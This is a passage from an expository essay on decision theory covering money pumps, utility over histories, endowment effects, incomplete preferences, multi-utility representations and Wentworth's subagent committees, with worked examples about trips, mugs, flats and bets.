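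This makes transitivity a real constraint again, but we could not check whether someone satisfies it by watching what they choose. Mamou also doubts that the test identifies the right people as rational. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because in Rome she feels homesick if she could have stayed at home. In her case we should split Rome, rather than home, into two outcomes, and she need not prefer "staying at home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she fails the test he passes. Dreier could require a fuller set of imagined comparisons, but Mamou thinks this would make rationality too demanding.

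Filipović makes the opposite complaint, that too many people pass the test. Herb could easily prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and have all the other imagined preferences that transitivity requires. He would then pass the test, even though his choices would be just as circular.

Mamou's own answer is that decision theory always assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent. Maurice can offer a description with three outcomes or one with four, but he can't claim that both are complete. If he cares about cowardice, the description with three outcomes is wrong. Mamou thinks a separate theory of how to represent decisions should determine which description is correct, and that Broome was wrong to expect decision theory to do this.

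This stops agents from changing the description whenever it suits them, but it doesn't rule out Herb, who cares very much about which other shares are on offer. Filipović traces the difficulty to using the agent's interests twice, both to rank outcomes and to determine what counts as an outcome. Whenever an agent would rank an option in two places, its reason for doing so also justifies treating the option as two.

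Mamou considers whether Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory could avoid the need for a correct description. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a vague option is the average of the more specific ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. If H is staying at home and C is being a coward, then

Des(H) = P(C | H) × Des(H and C) + P(not C | H) × Des(H and not C).

Suppose staying at home is worth 10 to Maurice if it isn't cowardly and 0 if it is, while Rome is worth 7 and mountaineering 4. If the chance of cowardice is 0.2, staying at home is worth 8, which is more than Rome. If the chance is 0.8, staying at home is worth 2, which is less than either trip. No fixed probability produces a cycle. Maurice's preferences cycle because the probability depends on the alternative, going from 0 when it is Rome to 1 when it is mountaineering. Mamou argues that the theory still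 can't settle whether Maurice is rational, since Maurice can reply that "staying at home" alone never described the choice he faced.

### One sequence of choices or a whole policy

Another reply to the triviality worry is that we often know more about an agent than what it did on one occasion. This extra knowledge rules out only some utility functions.

Suppose an observer sees the cycle-detecting agent swap A for C, swap C for B, and refuse to swap B for A. The observer has no reason to suspect cyclic preferences, because an agent that likes B best, C second and A least would do the same if the differences were worth more to it than the fees. So this one sequence of choices fits an ordinary utility function over items and money.

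Now suppose the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. If the agent started with B and a trader offered A, it would accept, whereas an agent that liked B best would refuse. It would accept because it prefers A to B and has not held A before. The observer can then reject every utility function that depends only on the items and money the agent ends up with.

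However much the observer learns, they still can't rule out that the agent maximizes some utility function over histories. Shah's construction starts from the agent's whole policy, so it already covers every hypothetical sequence of offers. Learning more about an agent's behaviour makes a claim about its preferences testable only if the claim specifies in advance which features of a history matter. The choice of features is often fairly obvious. For example, a biologist studying how bacteria look for food can treat energy as a limited resource and claim that a bacterium uses it efficiently. That claim would be false if the bacterium wasted energy.

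### Only simple utility functions

We could also try to give some content to the claim that an agent maximizes utility by counting only simple utility functions. Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses a connection between utility and goals. On his account, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximizing expected utility. This model could be best because it saves effort. To predict a chess program's next move, you could work through its source code, but you would usually do better to ask what you would play if you wanted to win. The model could also be best because it is the shortest accurate description of the system's behavior.

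The twitching robot fails this test. A short computer program could predict its behaviour by printing "twitch" again and again. Another program could contain a model of the whole world and select whichever action best produced the robot's actual behaviour and its consequences. This program would be much longer but no more accurate. Fernandez compares its utility function to explaining an event by saying that the woman down the street is a witch and she did it. That explanation fits whatever happened, so no one could have used it to predict what would happen.

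The length of a program depends on the programming language. But any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using a translator of fixed length, so the length of a description differs between the two languages by at most the length of the translator. This difference matters little for a chess program, where "it tries to win" replaces an enormous list of positions and moves, but it matters more for short policies. Shah's original function scores actions directly, so it doesn't need a model of the world. To turn a policy into a program that maximizes this function, we add a few lines that look up the recommended action and give it a score of 1. The result is only slightly longer than the policy alone, and in a different language it might be shorter.

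Physical limits also give us reason to expect policies to be fairly simple. A policy without any pattern would need a separate entry for every possible history. After 300 yes-or-no observations there are about 2 × 10^90 possible histories, and the observable universe has only roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could build an agent with such a policy. But a simple policy need not involve a goal. For example, an engineer could make a robot twitch by connecting a random number generator to its motors.

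Shah objected that Fernandez's definition depends on who is doing the predicting. For many people without technical knowledge, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they shouldn't worry that it will take over the world. A commenter answered that a system, such as a mouse, can be goal-directed without being dangerous, and that the danger grows with the system's power to achieve its goals. Another commenter argued that to find out whether a utility function is the best model of a system, we would have to work out how the system behaves and compare this with what various maximizers would do. By then we could probably answer our questions about its behaviour directly.

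If the utility function must be simple, an agent can fail to maximize utility, since some policies fit no simple function. But the excluded policies are complicated ones, which need not be the ones that lose money. Consider a function that gives an agent 1 point for each swap to an item it prefers to the one it holds. The agent that accepts all three of the trader's offers scores 3, the maximum, and pays three fees to get back to A. To fit the cycle-detecting agent, we could add a penalty of 10 points for taking back an item it has already given up. That agent would then score 2 by stopping at B and −7 by closing the cycle. Both functions are simple, but the first is simpler, even though the agent it fits loses more money.

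## Is an agent that keeps what it holds maximizing a utility that depends on its holdings?

Endowment-indexed utility may seem a more modest way than utility over histories to describe an agent that avoids money pumps by keeping what it has. It depends on only one extra fact, what the agent currently holds, whereas utility over histories can depend on everything the agent has ever seen or done.

Suppose someone who owns a mug refuses to swap it for a pen, and would also refuse to swap the pen for the mug if she owned the pen. An ordinary utility function can fit these refusals by giving the mug and the pen the same number, since someone who is indifferent has no reason to bother swapping. But suppose she still refuses when the trader adds $1 to either offer. If she always likes having an extra dollar, no utility function over the goods fits her choices:

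- She keeps the mug when she could have the pen and $1, so u(mug) ≥ u(pen + $1) > u(pen).
- She keeps the pen when she could have the mug and $1, so u(pen) ≥ u(mug + $1) > u(mug).

The mug would need a higher utility than the pen and also a lower one. The contradiction disappears if her utility function takes the form u(item | holding). For example, she might value whichever item she holds at $7 and the other at $4:

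| She holds | Keeping it | The other item | The other item and $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Pen | 7 | 4 | 5 |

She now maximizes utility by refusing every swap until the trader adds more than $3.

People tend to value things more once they own them, which economists call the endowment effect. *Deviations of rational choice*, a paper on context effects, gives the example of someone who receives a Beethoven recording and can exchange it for an equally appealing Debussy. If ownership made no difference, people would switch about half the time, but in experiments they rarely switch.

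### Mandler's objection

Behavioural economists usually explain such behaviour by letting preferences change with endowments. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objected that this in effect splits one person into a separate agent for each endowment she might have. We can then no longer test many claims about her preferences, or tell whether her decisions help or harm her.

The claim that an agent maximizes a utility that depends on its holdings is hard to test, because a version of Shah's construction works here too. If we assign a utility of 0 to the agent's current holding, 1 to every swap it would accept, and −1 to every swap it would refuse, the agent maximizes this function whatever its trading rule. This works even for the agent that pays to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. When it holds A, it assigns higher utility to getting C for a fee than to keeping A,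 and when it holds C, it assigns higher utility to getting B for a fee than to keeping C. The function changes after each trade, so no single function has to rank all three items in a circle.

A trader could still test whether the mug's owner maximizes such a utility by letting her exchange the mug for a pen or a lamp, then for a lamp or a notebook, then for a pen or a notebook, always starting her with the mug. If she does, her choices among the three items would have to be transitive, because they all come from u(item | mug). But those choices wouldn't show what she would do after taking the pen, and money pumps depend on what agents do after they trade.

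The difficulty about welfare arises even when we know both of her utility functions. Suppose her employer takes the mug and gives her a pen. She is $3 worse off by the function she had before, but $3 better off by the one she has now. We could count only the comparisons on which both functions agree. She would then be better off with the pen and $4 than with the mug, while the pen and $1 would be neither better nor worse than the mug. But this is a single ranking with gaps, which doesn't depend on what she holds.

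Mandler proposed such a ranking as the alternative. On his account, her preferences are incomplete but never change, and she keeps what she has unless she is offered something she strictly prefers. Bewley's inertia is a formal version of this rule. Her ranking doesn't compare the mug with the pen, or the mug with the pen and $1, which explains all her refusals. The account also rules out the agent that pays to go round the cycle, because that agent would have to strictly prefer C to A, B to C, and A to B, which no transitive ranking allows.

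The two accounts also differ in how much reason they give to expect the habit to last. Mandler complained that changing preferences make it hard to predict when people will adopt a different decision rule. If keeping the status quo protects someone whose preferences have gaps, she has no reason to give up the habit.

### What a fixed ranking with gaps can explain

Mandler developed this account in his book *Economics without Preferences* (2025). An agent may have several conflicting attitudes towards its options and approve a change only when all of them favour it. It will still sell a good if the offer is generous enough, but there is a range of prices at which it will neither buy nor sell. People therefore demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, even though their judgments about it stay the same.

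Mandler argues that one set of judgments can explain everything an agent chooses over time, which gives the theory predictive power. He charges that behavioural economics risks becoming unfalsifiable by allowing a separate preference at every decision. Gerasimou (2015) makes the single-preference approach mathematically precise with a model that derives status quo bias from one acyclic and generally incomplete preference relation. The relation does not depend on the agent's reference point, and when it is complete, the model reduces to ordinary rational choice.

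Experiments give some support for stable preferences with gaps. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues offered people choices between real goods. One group had to choose, while the other could pay a small cost to defer. A model with incomplete preferences explained the second group's choices and deferrals better than ordinary rational choice did, and the choices this group made were generally more consistent than those of the group that had to choose. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) found that models of stable preferences explained the choices of nearly 60% of subjects well. However, these models allowed for ties as well as gaps, so the figure doesn't show how many people have gaps.

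Mandler's account doesn't make welfare easy to judge either. On his account, a forced swap of the mug for the pen makes the owner neither better nor worse off. Mandler accepts that if many people have such gaps in their preferences, a wide range of government policies will count as efficient. His example is pollution. People say that a little more would do far more harm than a little less would do good, so a cost-benefit test approves a wide range of pollution levels. Someone's decision to keep what she has also doesn't show that she considers it better, so it is harder to work out how much compensation she should get for losing it. The advantage over endowment-indexed utility is that the clear comparisons stay fixed. For example, losing $1 for nothing in return always makes her worse off.

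### Psychological and revealed preference

The mug owner's judgments can be orderly even though her choices form a cycle. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, explained this by distinguishing her psychological preferences, which are her judgments about what would be better for her, from her revealed preferences, which are her choices. Only her psychological preferences can be incomplete.

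Here are three of her choices, each from a different starting point:

| She holds | Offer | What she does | Revealed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Pen | Keeps the mug | Mug over pen |
| Pen | Mug and $1 | Keeps the pen | Pen over mug and $1 |
| Mug | An identical mug and $1 | Accepts | Mug and $1 over mug |

Her revealed preferences are cyclic, but only the last choice expresses a judgment that one option is better. In the other two, she keeps what she has because she judges neither option better.

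A trader can't turn this circle into a money pump. He might try to move her from the mug and $1 to the pen, and then to the mug alone. She refuses the pen because she doesn't strictly prefer it to what she holds. If she starts with the pen instead, she refuses the mug.

More generally, if her psychological preferences are transitive, she never ends up with something worse than an item she has held or refused. Each swap takes her to something she strictly prefers, so by transitivity she prefers her final holding to everything she held earlier. For refused offers, suppose she refuses a lamp while holding the mug, then swaps the mug for a pen she prefers to it. If she preferred the lamp to the pen, she would also prefer the lamp to the mug, and so would have accepted the lamp when it was offered.

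This protection disappears if her psychological preferences are not transitive. Suppose she prefers the lamp to the pen and the pen to the mug, but has a gap between the lamp and the mug. Holding the mug, she refuses the lamp and then accepts the pen. She ends up with a dominated outcome, because she could have had the lamp. A cycle in her psychological preferences is even worse, because she strictly prefers every swap the trader offers, so her habit of keeping what she has never stops her from trading.

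So the habit avoids losses because it relies on transitive judgments, even if her choices are not transitive. But it can still make her miss gains. Suppose she holds the pen and refuses to swap it for the mug, not knowing that the trader would then have given her the pen back and $5 in exchange for the mug.

### Choices without preferences

Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025), in *Choices without preferences*, turned Mandler's approach into a psychological theory. They divide decisions into an evaluation phase, in which a person compares the options, and an implementation phase, in which she decides what to do if the comparison gives no answer. They think the endowment effect arises in the implementation phase, where people are conservative and avoid trades that their preferences don't settle. Psychologists usually attribute the effect to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more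 weight than gains of the same size, which belongs to the evaluation phase.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, describe a mug that its owner values at between $5 and $10, with no exact price at which she would be indifferent. If she is conservative, she will buy such a mug only for less than $5 and sell it only for more than $10. Her preferences would be complete only if she could name a price with infinite precision, which they consider unreasonable to demand.

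To test whether the difference between buying and selling prices requires ownership, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie showed 470 students a picture of a university mug. They asked some to imagine owning it and others to imagine buying it. Two further groups imagined choosing between the mug and some money, so they owned neither. Each group stated a cutoff:

| Question | Average cutoff |
|---|---|
| Above what price would you sell the mug? | $11.23 |
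| Below what price would you buy the mug? | $7.02 |
| Above what amount would you take the money rather than the mug? | $9.50 |
| Below what amount would you take the mug rather than the money? | $7.36 |

Sellers asked for $4.21 more than buyers would pay, which is the usual endowment effect. But the cutoffs of the two groups that owned nothing also differed, by $2.14. Someone with a single utility function for when she owns neither item should have the same cutoff however the question is asked. With a gap, she may be as hesitant to say that she would take $8 over the mug as to say that she would take the mug over $8.

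The wording came from an earlier study of vague words. Bonini and colleagues asked some Italians for the smallest height that makes a man tall, and others for the greatest height that makes a man not tall. The average answers were 181.5 cm and 160.5 cm. People apparently avoided calling men between those heights either tall or not tall. The mug experiment might therefore measure reluctance to make a claim rather than reluctance to trade, especially since nobody received a mug or any money. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie regard the two kinds of reluctance as similar, because both keep people from acting arbitrarily when their values don't determine what to do.

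*Choices without preferences* also connects gaps with the sunk cost effect, in which money already spent influences later decisions. Suppose a mug is worth between $5 and $10 to someone, and she buys it for $8 and later sells it for $6. Her preferences permit each decision, but she ends up $2 poorer with no mug. She can avoid this loss by refusing to sell for less than she paid. Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability would forbid her to take the $8 into account, but taking it into account doesn't go against any of her preferences.

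This way of filling gaps is called coherent arbitrariness. The agent makes an arbitrary choice once and then treats it as a precedent. When the agent holds more than one item, this can work out better than keeping the status quo. Suppose the agent holds a mug and a pen. A trader offers a better pen for the mug, and then a better mug for the pen. If the agent has gaps between mugs and pens, it refuses both offers under the status quo rule, even though accepting both would have given it a better pen and a better mug.

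An agent that follows precedents can't fall into this trap. If it refuses the better pen, it commits to ranking its mug above that pen. Since it prefers the better pen to its own pen and the better mug to its own mug, it must rank the better mug above its own pen, so it accepts the second offer.

Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, who credit Mandler with noticing traps of this kind, ran simulations to see how common they are. Their simulated agents held two goods, each with two scores, and preferred one good to another only when neither score was lower. Over 50 rounds of random offers, an agent that kept the status quo ended up with a worse bundle than the precedent-following agent in only 0.34% of runs, and never with a better one.

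But following precedents requires a good memory. When an agent that followed precedents had a 1% chance of forgetting each one in each round, the status quo agent sometimes came out ahead. At 10%, the status quo agent's advantage was much larger. The status quo agent needs no memory of past trades, and in these simulations it did almost as well as an agent that remembered its precedents perfectly.

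### What speaks for endowment-indexed utility

Mandler's objection is strongest when preferences may change with endowments in any way. Theories that restrict the changes make predictions. For instance, ownership might always add $3 to an item's value, as it did for the mug and the pen. If v(item) is the item's value without ownership, the agent swaps X for Y only when v(Y) exceeds v(X) by more than $3. Every trade then raises v, so nobody can pump this agent.

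An agent with gaps in its preferences could make the same swaps. It would strictly prefer Y to X whenever Y was worth over $3 more, and have a gap between them otherwise. An observer who saw only single swaps couldn't distinguish the two agents. But if they held neither item, the agent with the ownership premium would choose the one with the higher v, while the agent with gaps might have no preference.

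Economists have developed several restricted theories. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) proposes a general theory of conditional preferences. Another family consists of axiomatic models of status quo bias, such as Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias*. More recently, *Exogenous Endowment—Endogenous Reference Point* models an agent that compares its options with the best available item in the same category as its endowment. The model predicts that people will tend to stay in the category but not necessarily keep the item. A mug's owner might readily trade it for a better mug but resist trading it for a pen. Observation could show this prediction to be false, so a theory in which utility depends on holdings can be testable.

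Utility can also depend on holdings when tastes stay the same. *Consumption experience, choice experience and the endowment effect* describes a model by Loomes and colleagues in which people are unsure how much they will enjoy things. Suppose X will give you a utility of 1 in one mood and 0 in another, Y will do the reverse, and you are equally likely to be in either mood. If you hold Y, switching to X gives you an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 1. If losses count double, the switch is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½, so you keep Y. By the same calculation, you would keep X if you held it.

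Here, the two holders share tastes and an attitude to losses, so they aren't really distinct agents. We can also compare their welfare, at least if we ignore the displeasure of losing something, because X and Y each have an expected utility of ½. If that displeasure matters for its own sake, keeping X is better for someone who already has it.

The choice between these explanations also affects how we understand public policy. *Nudging to donate organs* considers why more people become donors when donation is the default. People might have no preference about donating and follow what they take to be the policy-maker's recommendation, or they might prefer whatever the policy-maker recommends. If the second explanation is right, changing the default changes what people want, not just what they do.

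Neither loss aversion nor Bewley's model of incomplete preferences predicts the pattern of status quo bias that Maltz and Romagnoli (2015) found in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*. They varied whether people knew the probabilities attached to each of two options. The bias appeared when the probabilities were unknown for just one option, whether or not that option was the status quo. It did not appear when the probabilities were known for both options or unknown for both.

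The mug experiment is also consistent with both explanations. Gaps could account for the $2.14 difference between the groups that owned nothing, and ownership could account for the additional $2.07 between sellers and buyers. But the evidence that ownership added anything fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.079).

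## How do several utility functions at once describe an agent with gaps?

A multi-utility representation describes an agent with a set of utility functions that all apply at once, whereas endowment-indexed utility gives the agent a different function for each thing it might hold. The agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function in the set ranks X at least as high as Y. It has a preferential gap between X and Y when some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher.

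Two utility functions, the scores for space and for quiet, are enough to describe the agent that compares flats. As before, A = (10, 2), A+ = (11, 3) and B = (3, 9).

In this example we already knew the two scores. When we start with only the agent's preferences, the multi-utility theorem shows when a set of utility functions can represent them.

### The theorem for lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted in 1944 that people may not always be able to decide which of two options they prefer. They thought a theory without completeness would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop one. Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without the axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. Aumann (1964) corrected it, because one of the theorems was false unless he strengthened the continuity assumption or considered only preferences that finitely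 many linear functions could define.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a theorem that uses a set of utility functions. The theorem drops completeness but keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of transitivity and independence. It also requires a form of continuity: if one sequence of lotteries approaches p and another q, and the agent weakly prefers each lottery in the first sequence to its counterpart in the second, then it weakly prefers p to q.

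Preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

the agent weakly prefers p to q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected utility of lottery p according to the function u. A 2002 draft of the paper notes that this continuity condition is slightly stronger than the one economists sometimes use. The prizes must also form what mathematicians call a compact space. Any finite set of prizes qualifies, and so does the range of all amounts from $0 to $100.

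A geometric argument explains why a set of utility functions describes the agent. With finitely many prizes, a lottery is a list of probabilities, and swapping q for p changes the list by p − q. By independence, the agent's attitude to the swap depends only on this difference. If the agent welcomes two changes, it also welcomes their sum and any positive multiple of either, so the welcome changes form a cone. We can carve out any such cone by making flat cuts through its tip and keeping one side of each. Each cut corresponds to a utility function, because the side we keep contains exactly the changes that don't lower that function's expected value.

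If the agent's preferences are complete, then for any change, it welcomes the change or its reverse. The cone of changes it welcomes then fills half of the space, so a single cut, and thus a single utility function, is enough to define it. Gaps in the preferences make the cone narrower, so defining it takes more cuts and therefore more utility functions.

The theorem also determines how the agent ranks lotteries over flats, if the scores for space and quiet are its utilities. A coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 6.5 for space and 5.5 for quiet. Suppose another flat, C, scores 6 for space and 5 for quiet. The agent has gaps between A and C and between B and C, but it strictly prefers the toss to C.

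### Different sets for the same preferences

Several sets of functions can represent the same preferences. We can multiply the score for space by 3 or add 7 to the score for quiet without changing any comparison. We can also include the sum of the two scores as a third function. If one lottery scores at least as high as another on both space and quiet, its sum is also at least as high, so the third function never creates a new gap.

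But replacing quiet with the sum would remove the gap. A and B both have a sum of 12, and A has more space, so the agent would strictly prefer A.

Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they expand into the same larger set. To expand a set, we add all the functions we can get by multiplying its members by non-negative numbers, summing them, adding constants and taking limits. For an agent with complete preferences, this reduces to the familiar result that the zero point and the unit of utility are conventions.

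So the number of functions in the set means nothing by itself. We can also rescale each function separately without changing the preferences, so the preferences don't set an exchange rate between space and quiet. An agent that added the scores, or tripled the score for space before adding, would have to get its exchange rate from something other than these preferences.

### Completions

A completion is a complete ranking that keeps every strict preference of an incomplete one and fills in its gaps. For the flats, we can construct completions by giving space a weight w between 0 and 1 and quiet the remaining weight:

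u(flat) = w × space + (1 − w) × quiet.

This gives A a utility of 2 + 8w and B a utility of 9 − 6w. The completion ranks A higher if w is above ½, B higher if w is below ½, and the two equally if w is ½.

Aumann's theory used functions of this kind. An Aumann utility gives a higher expected value to p than to q whenever the agent strictly prefers p, and equal values whenever the agent is indifferent. But p can also have a higher value when the agent's preferences have a gap between p and q. Dubra and colleagues prove that an Aumann utility always exists under their conditions, but point out that we can't recover the agent's preferences from it. Someone who knew only that w = 0.7 would conclude that the agent strictly prefers A to B.

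The score for space is not an Aumann utility, because it gives (10, 2) and (10, 3) equal values although the agent strictly prefers the quieter flat. *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno 2017) shows that we can always choose the set so that every function in it is an Aumann utility. For the flats, we could take all the weighted sums with w strictly between 0 and 1. The agent's preferences are then exactly those that all these completions share.

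### Uncertain probabilities

An agent can also have gaps because it doesn't know how likely things are. In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a model in which the agent has a single utility function but a set of probability distributions. The agent strictly prefers X to Y only if X has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

Suppose a bet pays 100 if some event E occurs and nothing otherwise. The agent cares only about expected money, and its probabilities for E run from 0.4 to 0.6. It can buy the bet, or it can sell the bet to someone else and pay out 100 if E occurs. The expected gains are:

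| Price | Buying, if E has probability 0.4 | Buying, if 0.6 | Selling, if 0.4 | Selling, if 0.6 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | +5 | +25 | −5 | −25 | Buys |
| 50 | −10 | +10 | +10 | −10 | Nothing |
| 65 | −25 | −5 | +25 | +5 | Sells |

The agent buys at any price below 40 and sells at any price above 60. An expected-utility maximizer with a probability of 0.5 would buy below 50 and sell above 50, so it would do nothing only at exactly 50.

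At a price of 50, the agent has no strict preference among buying, selling and declining, so its preferences allow any of the three. It declines and keeps the status quo because of inertia, which Bewley added as a separate assumption.

Evidence can close this kind of gap. If the agent learned that the probability of E was at least 0.55, it would buy at 50. The other agent would still not know how to trade space against quiet after learning more about the flats.

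An agent may be unsure about both probabilities and utilities. Analysts sometimes use a set of probability distributions and a set of utility functions, and allow any pairing of the two. This is convenient when they have assessed the two sets separately, but Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, considers its axiomatic basis uncompelling. A more general method uses a set of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function. It suits a group of advisers who differ in both beliefs and values.

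Sets of probability-utility pairs have an awkward feature. Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has utility 1, and a consolation prize falls between them. One adviser gives rain a probability of 0.2 and the prize a utility of 0.2. A second adviser uses 0.8 for both. If both advisers rank X at least as high as Y, then X's average expected utility is also at least as high as Y's, so we can add this average to the set without changing the preferences.

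The average gives rain a probability of 0.5. The prize contributes (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8)/2 = 0.34 to expected utility when it rains and (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.16 when it is dry. Dividing each by 0.5 gives the prize a utility of 0.68 in the rain and 0.32 in dry weather. The average therefore makes the prize look better in the rain, although neither adviser thinks the weather affects how good it is.

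Nau therefore starts with functions whose utilities may depend on the state of the world. He shows that the usual axiom against such dependence guarantees only that the set contains at least one ordinary pair of a probability distribution and a utility function. He has to strengthen the axiom to represent the preferences by ordinary pairs alone. If preferences are complete, the usual axiom is enough, and the set shrinks to one pair. So in the classical theory, completeness also helps theorists separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Nau adds that even then the separation rests partly on convention, because no one could tell from the agent's choices whether its true utilities depend on the state.

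### Choosing when there is a gap

An agent with gaps might follow rules other than inertia. Under maximality, the agent may choose any option unless it strictly prefers another available option. A stricter rule permits only options that rank highest on at least one of the agent's utility functions, such as a weighted sum of space and quiet.

Suppose A, A- = (9, 1), B and C = (6, 5) are all available:

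| Rule | What the agent may choose |
|---|---|
| Maximality | A, B or C |
| Best on some weighted sum | A or B |
| Inertia, when it holds C | C |
| Inertia, when it holds A- | A |

Maximality permits C because neither A nor B is better than C in both respects. But no weighting makes C the best, because its weighted sum, 5 + w, at least matches A's only if w is at most 3/7 and at least matches B's only if w is at least 4/7.

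The stricter rule seems preferable if the agent can toss a coin. A toss between A and B has better expected scores than C for both space and quiet, so even maximality excludes C once the toss is an option. If the agent can't toss a coin, the case for the stricter rule is weaker. Someone who dislikes both cramped and noisy flats might reasonably choose C, although that would suggest that the scores don't fully capture what she wants.

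Inertia applies only when there is a status quo, and someone looking for her first flat doesn't have one. Inertia can also leave more than one choice open. If the agent held a flat that scored (2, 1), it would strictly prefer A, B and C to that flat, and inertia wouldn't determine which to take.

An agent that used the same weight every time would be an ordinary utility maximizer. If it used a different weight for each choice, it could swap A for B when it weighted quiet heavily and then B for A- when it weighted space heavily. Maximality allows both swaps, but inertia forbids them. So an observer who knows only the set of utility functions can't tell whether the agent will avoid this loss.

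### A committee whose members have vetoes

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, interprets the set of utility functions as giving the agent inertia, a tendency to keep what it has. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he imagines an agent that prefers pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to one. If it has only one of the toppings, it won't swap it for the other.

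Wentworth compares the agent to a committee that must approve every change unanimously. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each member approves a change unless it lowers that member's utility. Both therefore approve adding a topping, but one or the other vetoes any swap between pepperoni and mushrooms.

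Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences if we read a missing preference as a wish to keep the current option. The smallest such committee has as many members as the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas. If the number of options is finite, a finite committee is always enough.

Wentworth contrasts the committee with what he calls a weak utility function, which ranks options correctly where the agent has a preference and arbitrarily elsewhere. This is much like an Aumann utility for options without lotteries. If the agent has no preference between pepperoni and mushrooms, we could give pepperoni a 1 and mushrooms a 2, or the reverse. Wentworth objects that using such a function treats the gap as a hidden preference, whereas the committee keeps whichever topping it has.

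Wentworth also applies the idea to preferences that depend on the past. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. He splits New York into two states according to where she came from. She can't move from one of these states to the other, so she has no preference between them. Financial markets are his main example. In general, no single utility function describes a market, because its trades depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and the traders won't spontaneously redistribute it.

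Splitting New York is the same technique as splitting "staying at home" to make Maurice's preferences transitive, and it has the same problem. Unless we limit which parts of the past can count, we can also find a committee for the agent that pays three fees to get back to A.

The members need not be real parts of the agent. An agent could make the same pattern of choices because it has limited information or too little time to think. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suggest that a set of utilities can reflect a lack of confidence in one's own tastes, perhaps because one hasn't thought them through. If so, further thought might remove some functions from the set and close some gaps. A committee might instead strike a bargain, such as the contract described in *Why Not Subagents?*, in which members give up some of their vetoes.

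Wentworth left open whether a similar result holds under uncertainty, but he conjectured that any system that avoids wasting resources would then behave like a committee of expected-utility maximizers. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues comes close to this for lotteries with known probabilities, but it assumes the independence axiom rather than deriving it from the avoidance of losses. It also concerns fixed preferences, so it doesn't cover agents whose preferences depend on their past.

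### A cautious way to fill the gaps

So far, each completion has been an expected-utility ranking. In 2010, Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler studied a different kind by asking how a Bewley-style agent might choose when it has to. A cautious agent takes a certain option over an uncertain one unless it can establish that the uncertain one is at least as good. They showed that such an agent ranks every option by its lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities.

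Ranking options by their lowest expected utility keeps all the strict preferences in Bewley's model. If X has a higher expected utility than Y under every probability distribution in the set, then Y does worse than X even under the distribution where X does worst. Y's lowest expected utility is therefore below X's.

The ranking is complete, since every option has a lowest expected utility, but an agent who follows it doesn't maximize expected utility. When the probability of E lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet that pays 100 if E happens has a lowest expected value of 40, and so does a bet that pays 100 if E doesn't happen. If a fair coin decides which bet the agent gets, the agent has a 50% chance of winning whatever the probability of E, so the coin toss has an expected value of 50. The agent therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to both bets, which an expected-utility maximizer never does.

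The preference also violates independence. The agent is indifferent between the bets, so mixing an equal chance of the bet against E into each should leave it indifferent. Instead, one mixture is worth 50 and the other 40. So an agent can have complete and transitive preferences, and a number for every option, without satisfying the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

The cautious agent also trades differently from an agent with inertia. If both own the bet on E and someone offers them 50 for it, the cautious agent sells, because it values the bet at only 40. The agent with inertia keeps the bet, because it would be worth 60 if the probability of E were 0.6. The two agents behave the same way when they start with cash and consider buying the bet.

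Valenzuela-Stookey's *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) constructs a similar completion for people who find complicated gambles hard to evaluate. In the model, an agent fully understands a gamble only if it has at most N different payoffs. The agent brackets a more complicated gamble between simple ones that never pay more than it does and simple ones that never pay less.

For example, take a gamble that pays 0, 60 or 100 with equal chances, and suppose N is 2. The best simple gamble that never pays more than this one yields 0, 60 or 60, which is worth 40 on average. The worst simple gamble that never pays less yields 0, 100 or 100, which is worth about 67. The agent therefore has a gap between the gamble and any certain amount between 40 and 67. A cautious agent would value the gamble at 40 and a "reckless" one at 67. The two agents have the same incomplete preferences but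 complete them differently. Valenzuela-Stookey finds that the cautious agents save more and put more of their savings into safe assets.

### Preferring a lottery to an outcome when neither prize is better

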